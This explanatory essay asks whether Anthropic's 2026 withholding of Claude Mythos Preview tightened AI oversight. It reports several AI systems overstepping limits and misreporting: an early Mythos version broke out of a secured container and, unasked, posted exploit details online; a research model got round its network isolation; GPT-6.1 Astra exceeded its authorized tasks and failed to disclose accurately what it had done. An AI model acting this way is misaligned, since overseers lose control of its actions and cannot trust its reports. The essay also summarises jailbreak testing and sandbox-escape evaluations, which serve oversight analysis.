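# Whether one developer's withholding of an AI model leads to tighter oversight of the whole industry

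## What it means to withhold a model, and what tighter oversight would be

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Developers usually sell access to such a model soon after they finish it. Occasionally a developer withholds a finished or nearly finished model, deciding for stated safety reasons not to make it generally available. Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, did this on 7 April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. That decision did not bind any other company. People who hope that such restraint spreads and people who fear that it prevents regulation both have to show that the decision changed the rules or habits under which the rest of the industry works.

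### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's main stated reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview was computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the company's tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in a sealed-off container with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to experiment. By their account, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour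 defenders in the long run. But attackers could benefit first, so the team wanted maintainers of critical software to start repairs before comparable models became widely available.

These are a company's measurements of its own product, and over 99% of the flaws still had no patch when it published them, so it could describe very few. Outsiders could check a little. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced one flaw in the OpenBSD operating system to a patch of 25 March in code that was otherwise about 27 years old. He said that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he still expected the caution to be justified. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a significant improvement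 on simulated attacks that take many steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's test results, reports that external testers also found limits. Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The jump in capability therefore looks real, but the damage a general release would have done is a forecast that can't be checked because the model was withheld.

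Quite a few organisations still got the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short chunk of text). Anthropic restricted participants to cybersecurity work and monitored their use for signs of misuse, but chose not to block suspicious exchanges, so that vetted defenders could use the model's full abilities. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company announced about 150 more members on 2 June, bringing the total to roughly 200.

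Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos did not result from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its formal assessment under the policy was that these risks remained low. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* nevertheless presents the handling of Mythos as a product of the policy. Because the decision was a judgement call, rivals have much less to copy than if Anthropic had applied a published rule with a threshold. Rivals could adopt such a rule, and both they and officials could use it to predict when Anthropic would next make such a decision.

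Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wrote in April that it eventually wanted all its users to have "Mythos-class" models, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. It released a Mythos-class model to the public one week later, on 9 June, nine weeks after its decision to restrict Mythos Preview.

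The June release came in two versions built on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for existing Glasswing users. They differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such substitution. It lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

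Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from calling all existing safeguards insufficient to launching the model publicly. Anthropic's head of product management told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the reason was greater confidence in the guardrails. The company's two June statements can be partly reconciled. On 2 June it said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and on 9 June it accepted less precision, conceding that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests. Even so, only a week separated "yet to develop" from "robust enough for a general release", so the safeguards were almost certainly close to ready on 2 June. Nolan also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. The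 filing doesn't establish a motive, but the dates fit both commercial and safety explanations.

### Forms of holding back

"Withholding" covers several practices that differ in who gets the model and when. In full withholding, nobody outside the company gets it. In a restricted release, only chosen organisations or vetted users get it, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps and studies the effects between them. A delay changes only the release date. A pause in training slows the model's development and so affects what the company itself can do, whereas the other practices affect only outsiders.

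| Date | Model and developer | What the developer did | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Published a small version first and the full model in November | Staged release |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Gave access to about 50 organisations for security work | Restricted release |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Rated it "critical" for cyber capability and released it in steps, with limits on cyber use | Staged and restricted release |
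| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | Dropped an October launch after internal safety tests | Full withholding |

Companies combine these forms. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), after a research model got round the network isolation meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI was withholding one model and pausing work because of another within the same fortnight. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models and start early training of its next model in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced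 AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the results "costly delays", though he described the training delay as a precaution that no particular danger had prompted.

The reasons changed over the year as well. In April Anthropic worried chiefly about what outsiders would do with its model, whereas OpenAI worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra would do by itself. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. A developer can address the first worry by choosing its customers carefully, but the second is just as much a problem when the only users are the developer's own staff.

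Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it heavily in this way, and a rule that applies only at release would miss that use. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and after a 24-hour internal review. During one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher. It did both and then, Anthropic disclosed, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. By November the issue had grown, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, had more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between the power of these systems and human control over them. unwire.hk, summarising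 her reporting, adds that people at both companies were discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use, and that an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that internal use alone would not guarantee safety.

### The ladder of oversight

"Tighter oversight" needs a scale. One workable scale is a ladder that ranks arrangements by how much choice they leave to the developer.

1. A shared norm: developers expect one another to test a dangerous model, or to hold it back, and a company that ignores the expectation loses reputation and nothing else.
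2. Voluntary review: a government body tests models before release, and a developer may decline without legal penalty.
3. Required disclosure: the law obliges developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, but nobody has to examine the model.
4. Mandatory review: the law requires testing or an audit, whether or not the reviewer can stop anything.
5. Power to block: an authority can forbid or halt a release.

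Governments need not adopt forms of oversight in order of strictness. One that has never set up routine testing may still find a legal way to stop a single release. The range of developers and models a measure covers matters as much as its strictness, since a disclosure law that covers every frontier developer and its internal models may constrain the industry more than a mandatory audit of one company. Briefings, hearings and worried speeches count as attention rather than oversight, though they may lead to it.

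Before April 2026, weaker forms of oversight existed but stronger ones mostly did not. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, tested models under voluntary agreements, and no federal law required testing of frontier models. Since January, California had required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The European Union had the strictest rules on paper. Since August 2025 its AI Act had required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but the European Commission's powers to enforce those duties were not due to start until August 2026. Britain relied on the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023 and depended on developers' cooperation for early access. Digital Watch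 concluded that Mythos had arrived with no binding duty to notify governments and no prior access for any independent technical authority. The first point is fair for the United States and Britain, but the second is wrong. Anthropic had given the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and two independent evaluators, METR and Epoch AI, had tested it before the announcement. Voluntary review did take place in this case, but Anthropic could have skipped it.

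### What would count as spillover

Spillover is the effect of one developer's restraint on the norms or rules that apply to other developers. Someone who claims spillover is claiming that the developer's decision made oversight of the industry tighter than it would have been if the developer had released the model, or had kept silent about it. These two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

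If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April without the later safeguards, and a wave of break-ins had followed, legislators might have moved faster and further than they did. Compared with that outcome, withholding the model could have left oversight looser, however much harm it prevented. If Anthropic had instead kept quiet and used the model internally, officials and rivals would have had less to react to, so the public decision probably drew more scrutiny to the industry than silence would have. But by April Anthropic could no longer have kept the model completely secret, because security researchers had found a draft announcement in late March among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left open to the public, according to Digital Watch. Some of the attention that followed would have come without any decision to withhold.

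The announcement also makes it hard to isolate the effect of withholding, because it revealed both that a model could now do these things and that its developer was holding it back. A finance minister who calls in the banks the next morning may be responding only to the model's capabilities, so the order of events alone can't show that withholding led to a rule. A clean test would need two equally capable models, one released and one withheld, under the same government at the same time, which never happens in practice. The available evidence is weaker, such as the reasons officials gave at the time, whether a proposal was already in draft before April, and whether the eventual rule was designed around the withheld model or some later accident.

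Withholding a model could lead to tighter oversight in several ways. A decision that loses the developer money may convince outsiders of something they would not have believed from a press release. Rivals may withhold their own models, either because they agree with the decision or because their customers and staff expect it. Officials briefed by the developer may be concerned enough to issue a general order or intervene in individual releases. A developer that has given up sales may lobby for rules that put its competitors under the same limits. Legislators may also act, although they respond to security incidents and voters too. Withholding a model could instead reduce oversight. Voluntary action can weaken demand for a law so much that it fails when it would otherwise have passed, an effect called forestalling, and a developer that never releases a model may never trigger the legal duties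 that apply on release.

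## What withholding a model tells people outside the company

When Anthropic announced in April that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, almost nobody outside the company could try the model. Bank supervisors and legislators had only the company's account of its own tests and the decision itself to judge by. Companies often exaggerate what their products can do, but they rarely turn customers away, so many people took the decision as evidence that the model was dangerous. The lawyer Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, called it a "wake-up call for many in government and the private sphere". The strength of that evidence depends on how often a company with an ordinary model would make the same decision.

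### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence set out the underlying idea in a 1973 paper on the job market. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. In Spence's model, a degree can inform employers even if it teaches nothing useful, because studying is less of a burden for able people. At some level of schooling, the higher wage makes the degree worthwhile for them but not for anyone else. Economists call such an act a costly signal. People believe it because sending it would not be worthwhile if the message were false. If a degree were easy enough for everyone to get, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

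A developer that withholds a model loses the sales of a general release (call them S). It avoids whatever harm the release would have done to the developer itself, such as lawsuits, lost customers and angry governments (L), and L is large only if the model is dangerous. It also gains something from being thought to have a powerful model and to have behaved responsibly (B). With a dangerous model, then, withholding pays if B is greater than S − L. With a harmless one L is close to zero, and withholding pays only if B is greater than S. The act separates dangerous models from harmless ones when B lies between those two values:

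S − L < B < S

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would earn $100 million from selling a model, lose $90 million from the damage if the model were dangerous, and gain a reputation worth $30 million by withholding it. A developer with a dangerous model gives up a net $10 million to gain $30 million, so it withholds. A developer with a harmless model would give up $100 million for the same gain, so it releases. But if the developer has only enough computing power to serve a fifth of the demand, lost sales fall to $20 million, and withholding becomes the better choice even for a harmless model. The same thing happens if the reputation is worth more than $100 million, or if a few large customers pay enough for restricted access to replace most of the missing revenue. In each case, outsiders can't tell from the withholding whether the model is dangerous, even if no developer lies.

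Withholding a model is a less clear signal than the degrees in Spence's account, for two reasons. A dangerous model is usually also very capable, so its developer may give up more sales by withholding it than the developer of a harmless model would, which weakens the signal. And even a perfect signal would reveal only what the developer believes about its model, which could be wrong.

### How much an outsider should infer

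Suppose that 20 of every 100 new frontier models are dangerous, and that developers withhold 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They then withhold 16 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. An outsider who hears that a developer has withheld a model should therefore raise the probability that it is dangerous from 0.20 to 16/24, or about 0.67. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

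If developers withhold 40% of harmless models for publicity or because they are short of computing power, the withheld models are 16 dangerous ones and 32 harmless ones, and the probability that a withheld model is dangerous falls to 16/48, or 0.33. That is still higher than the outsider's initial 0.2. Someone who thinks companies withhold models partly for show therefore has good reason to give the act less weight, but not to ignore it.

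The same arithmetic applies to models that developers release. In the first case they release 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones, so an outsider should give a released model only about a 5% chance of being dangerous. This low estimate depends on the assumption that developers withhold most dangerous models. If one company is cautious and its rivals are not, outsiders learn very little from a rival's release about whether the model is dangerous.

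Because Anthropic made a judgement call and applied no published threshold, outsiders can hardly estimate whether its own figure is nearer 10% or 40%.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it gained

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its most capable model. Nobody outside the company can estimate the lost revenue well, partly because many would-be customers presumably bought an older Claude model instead. Besides the usage credits of up to $100 million, Anthropic pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reports that the company had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, so the credits and donations together came to at most about a third of one per cent of that round. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it pays only for running the model.

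Anthropic's gains are easier to see. The security technologist Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. The restricted release kept some of the world's richest software companies as users, at a high price per token once the credits ran out. Anthropic's standing in Washington was also at stake, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. That label can drive away any customer that also works for the government. RTÉ suggested that Anthropic's briefings to officials about Mythos could have been an olive branch, or a shrewd sales pitch that showed the government what it was missing.

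So Anthropic gave something up by its decision, though perhaps not very much, and gained large benefits that withholding a harmless model with the same reputation would also have brought. For an outsider with no other evidence, that would put Mythos Preview nearer to 0.33 than to 0.67. OpenAI's full withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks like a stronger signal, because no partner was paying for access to it. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up only an improvement to its product.

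### The sceptics' case

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was the bluntest critic. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restriction was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it on you, and offers you a shelter for $100 million. Altman was partly promoting his own company, which competes with Anthropic for customers, when he said in the same interview that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases. He is still right that Anthropic had a commercial incentive to restrict the model, but that doesn't establish its motive, because it would have got the publicity whether or not the danger was real.

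Other sceptics suspected that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the model to everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote that this accusation grew louder as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety. OpenAI encouraged the suspicion. The Edge Singapore carried a report that OpenAI had written to investors just after the Mythos announcement, boasting that it had added computing capacity faster than Anthropic and saying that "compute is now a product constraint".

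A chip shortage would matter even if Anthropic's account of its motive is completely true, because a company loses little by turning away customers it could not have served. But a developer short of chips could more simply raise prices or tighten usage limits, without alarming the banks. A shortage would also delay the release until new chips arrived, while Anthropic's account implies a release once the safeguards were ready. The June release came with new safeguards, which fits Anthropic's account, but without the company's capacity figures nobody can rule out that new chips arrived at the same time.

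A third group thought that Anthropic had overrated the model. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". He objected that Anthropic had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection, in the test that produced the most alarming headlines. He also thought that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, also saw solid progress but no "nightmarish leap", because Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The same scores can be read as a larger improvement, since the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

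The criticism that has held up best is that outsiders could not check the claims. Schneier and David Lie wrote in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model's unfiltered output flagged sound code as broken. A tool that finds every real flaw but also raises thousands of false alarms still needs many experts to check its output, and would be much less useful to an amateur attacker.

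Some of these critics saw merit in the decision. Schneier and Lie called it "evidence of seriousness". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credited the company with admirable restraint while betting that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". A critic can think that a company oversold its model and still approve of its caution.

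### What independent testers found

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview before the launch. Its main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

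The institute also set "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model could complete any task before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the model's success rate on the easier apprentice tasks, more than 85%, was about the same as that of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its advantage was in carrying out many steps in sequence, which real break-ins require more than puzzles do.

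In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completions of Cooling Tower are harder to attribute to chance. In a separate set of shorter tasks, six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the institute was running out of problems hard enough to measure its ability.

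These simulations are easier than real targets because they have no defenders watching the network and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding supports Anthropic's claim of a jump in capability, but it is much less alarming than the most dire press coverage.

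In the May results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had in April. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. So by this measure, one company was withholding a model while another sold one about as capable as the version that had caused the alarm. The two releases may not have been equally risky, because the simulation measures what a model can do when a tester tells it to attack, and a paying customer first has to get past the developer's safeguards. Still, anyone who took OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 as a sign that it was much weaker would have been mistaken.

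### Attempts to reproduce the findings

Several security companies tried to find the same flaws with models anyone can use. All of them sell products that compete with or depend on this kind of work. They concentrated on two of Anthropic's published examples. One is a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that lets an attacker overflow a fixed block of memory. The other is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which takes some subtle reasoning about how numbers wrap around to find.

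Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* took the approach most favourable to the models. Fort, the founder of AISLE, whose software finds and repairs security flaws, gave eight small or cheap models only the faulty function, often with a hint, and asked them to assess it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked five public models to find the vulnerability, first in the entire file and then in the function alone, with eight runs per model each time. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent. The model first divided the file into chunks, and separate copies then investigated each chunk, for less than $30 per file.

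| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The whole file | GPT-5.4 partly right in 2 of 8 runs; no other model made it the main finding | Qwen 3.6-plus partly right in 1 of 8 runs; no other model made it the main finding |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly right in 8 of 8 runs | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 of 8 runs and partly right in 7 |
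| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into chunks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Since the model was the same, the search method must account for much of the difference. This supports Fort's main claim that the system around a model matters as much as the model. It also means a patient attacker with a public model could have found some of these flaws before April. But every tester already knew which file contained the flaw, and finding that file in an entire operating system is a large part of finding the flaw.

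Fort's results looked weaker once he tested for false alarms. A reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after it had been fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and four of them wrongly called it vulnerable in at least two runs. He published this himself and stated clearly that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. Many people who cited him were less careful. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Schneier, Marcus and Newport among those who relied on his study, so some of the expert scepticism in April came from a single vendor's experiment and should not be counted as independent evidence.

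None of these companies reproduced the part that worried Anthropic most, which was turning flaws into working attacks. In the FreeBSD case, Mythos had too little room for its attack code, so it delivered the code in pieces across 15 separate requests. Fort gave his models the same constraint. They proposed other workarounds, some plausible, but none proposed Mythos's solution, and he did not test whether theirs worked. Vidoc did not attempt the full attack. The reproductions therefore weaken the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but they give almost no reason to doubt the large gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox tests.

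Companies with access to Mythos reported both strengths and weaknesses. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW, a start-up that uses AI to test its customers' defences, found the model "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less good at validating exploits. XBOW also found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of flaws. Several vendors said that the new models worked best alongside experienced researchers. AISLE says that its own system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

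### Why a test is worth more than the act

The invented example can be extended to include an independent laboratory that correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In the weaker case, an outsider puts the probability that a withheld model is dangerous at 0.33. That probability rises to 0.82 if the laboratory flags the model and falls to 0.05 if it does not. Without any withholding, a flag would raise the outsider's original estimate from 0.2 to 0.69, slightly higher than the estimate after withholding in the favourable case.

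The exact figures depend on how good the laboratory is, and no real laboratory knows its error rates this precisely. Testing has an advantage whatever the figures, because a developer's desire for publicity or shortage of chips affects how often it withholds harmless models, but not how often a competent tester mistakes them for dangerous ones. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* makes a similar observation about the British institute, whose job was to measure the model's capabilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

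Giving the model to the institute was also a better signal than withholding it. A company that only pretends to have a dangerous model can gain a lot by refusing to sell it, but has good reason to avoid a government tester who may announce that the model is nothing special. Anthropic took that risk, but it could have declined, and a company with something to hide presumably would. Test results also go out of date, as happened within weeks with the newer checkpoint.

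Doubt about Anthropic's claims led some critics to ask for more oversight. Marcus quotes a friend who thought nobody could tell justified panic from advertising, "which is why we need government oversight!" Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers. People who believed Anthropic could want the same things because the model frightened them. Withholding a model can therefore increase demand for oversight even among people who think the developer is exaggerating, provided they care whether its claims are true and can't check for themselves.

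### Repeated warnings

After Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described the whole episode as "Scare, hype, release". He traced the pattern to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, written in part by people who later moved to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asked why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. It answered that the company's actions were understandable, but that the way it justified them gave cynics their arguments.

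Marcus mentions the safeguards on Fable 5 only in passing, although Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with them at launch. The public did not get what Anthropic had warned about in April. If nothing terrible follows such a release, that is equally consistent with a false alarm and with a true alarm followed by sensible precautions, so it is almost no evidence for either. People who remember GPT-2 will probably still draw conclusions from it.

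If enough outsiders decide that developers withhold 40% of harmless models rather than 10%, they will initially put the probability that the next withheld model is dangerous at 0.33 instead of 0.67, however dangerous it actually is. That model may come from a different company. Outsiders rarely keep a separate record for each developer, so a company that raises false alarms also damages its rivals' credibility.

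A developer can protect itself by publishing evidence of what the delay achieved. Anthropic has done this only in part. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company's progress report listed a great many flaws, almost none of them patched, and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Some evidence is more favourable. Gwern, in *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, summarises a post on hardening Firefox with Mythos as showing more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. A count from the maintainers of the flaws that partners repaired before the June release would do more to settle this argument than another statement from Anthropic about the model's dangers.

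## Whether other developers hold back too

When one developer withholds a model, others remain free to release theirs, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-5.5 on public sale. But withholding can change how much a rival gains by releasing, and a simple game-theory model shows when that change is big enough to affect the rival's decision.

### The release game

Suppose two developers have each finished a dangerous model, and each must release it or hold it back. The payoffs below are invented and are for one developer, but its rival faces the same ones.

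| This developer | Its rival | Payoff | Payoff if a lone release draws scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Holds | 4 | 2.5 |
| Holds | Holds | 3 | 3 |
| Releases | Releases | 2 | 2 |
| Holds | Releases | 1 | 1 |

If two developers both withhold their models, they give up sales, but neither loses customers to the other and both avoid the damage a release might do. If both release, they share the market and any damage. If only one releases, it wins customers from its rival, and the rival's withholding prevents little harm because the other dangerous model is still on sale.

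Without scrutiny, each developer does better by releasing its model, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by releasing instead of 3, and if the rival releases, it gets 2 instead of 1. So both release and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Setting a good example doesn't help here, because a rival that sees another company hold back can get 4 by releasing.

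Suppose that customers, staff and officials put pressure on any company that sells the kind of model its competitor thought too dangerous to release. If this pressure lowers a lone releaser's payoff from 4 to 2.5, a developer that expects its rival to hold does better by holding too. Both holding becomes stable, meaning that neither can gain by changing its decision alone. But both releasing is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to release still gets 2 by releasing and only 1 by holding.

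Which of these happens depends on what the developers expect of each other. If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p from holding back and 2 + 0.5p from releasing, so holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Heavier scrutiny lowers this threshold. If scrutiny reduced a lone releaser's payoff by 3, the threshold would be one-third.

A public decision to withhold could matter here, because the rival no longer has to guess whether the other developer will hold back. But the rival has to expect the restraint to last, and Anthropic's lasted nine weeks. Mutual restraint is also harder with more developers. If there are five rivals, and a release by any one of them would end the arrangement, a developer has to think each rival is about 92% likely to hold back, assuming they decide independently.

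In this example, only a developer that releases alone faces scrutiny. When both release, neither stands out, so a norm of releasing dangerous models can last as easily as a norm of withholding them. A law could subtract the same 1.5 from a developer's payoff for every dangerous release. Each developer would then get 0.5 if both released, less than the 1 it would get by withholding alone, so each would withhold no matter what it expected the other to do.

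### Promises with a penalty

The game does not include promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds them to a model of two teams racing for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions gives up some of its gains at each step and moves at speed 1. Skipping them lets a team move at a higher speed s, but if that team wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability r.

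Two careless teams finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so they do better as a pair only if they keep their winnings often enough to make up for the disasters. In a short race, the teams face a dilemma when

1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the value in the main simulations, this range runs from about 33% to 78%. Within it, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but companies that copy their more successful competitors drift towards carelessness. Above it, they drift towards caution without any intervention.

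Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to take precautions. The promise counts only if both make it. If a team promises and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a penalty. A partner that imposes the penalty loses some speed itself. A team that refuses to promise faces no penalty.

In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to promise to take precautions, take them with teams that also promised, race carelessly against teams that refused, and penalise teams that broke their promises. It works because a team that keeps its promises is never the only careful one, an outcome with a payoff of 1 in the release game. When a penalty reduced the enforcer's payoff as much as the cheat's, some teams that broke their promises survived.

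Anthropic's April decision was very different from this, because it didn't depend on what OpenAI did and nobody stood ready to penalise either company. The model is also limited, because a partner can always see who cheated and only the teams' own gains and losses count. Harm to a hospital that suffers a break-in is left out, so when Han and colleagues describe carelessness as collectively preferred at low risk, the collective includes only the companies.

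### GPT-2

OpenAI set off the first big argument about release norms for language models in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-2 could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It also wanted researchers to start discussing what they should publish. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. In its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

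According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers objected because they suspected a stunt for media attention and thought secrecy made it harder to check or repeat OpenAI's work. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, even if they doubted that this model was very dangerous.

Several other groups did hold back. In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face adopted a similar staged approach, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with their model Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, because that was the size others had made public. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and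 would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

Not everyone held back. Later that August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replica of the full-size model. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without its help.

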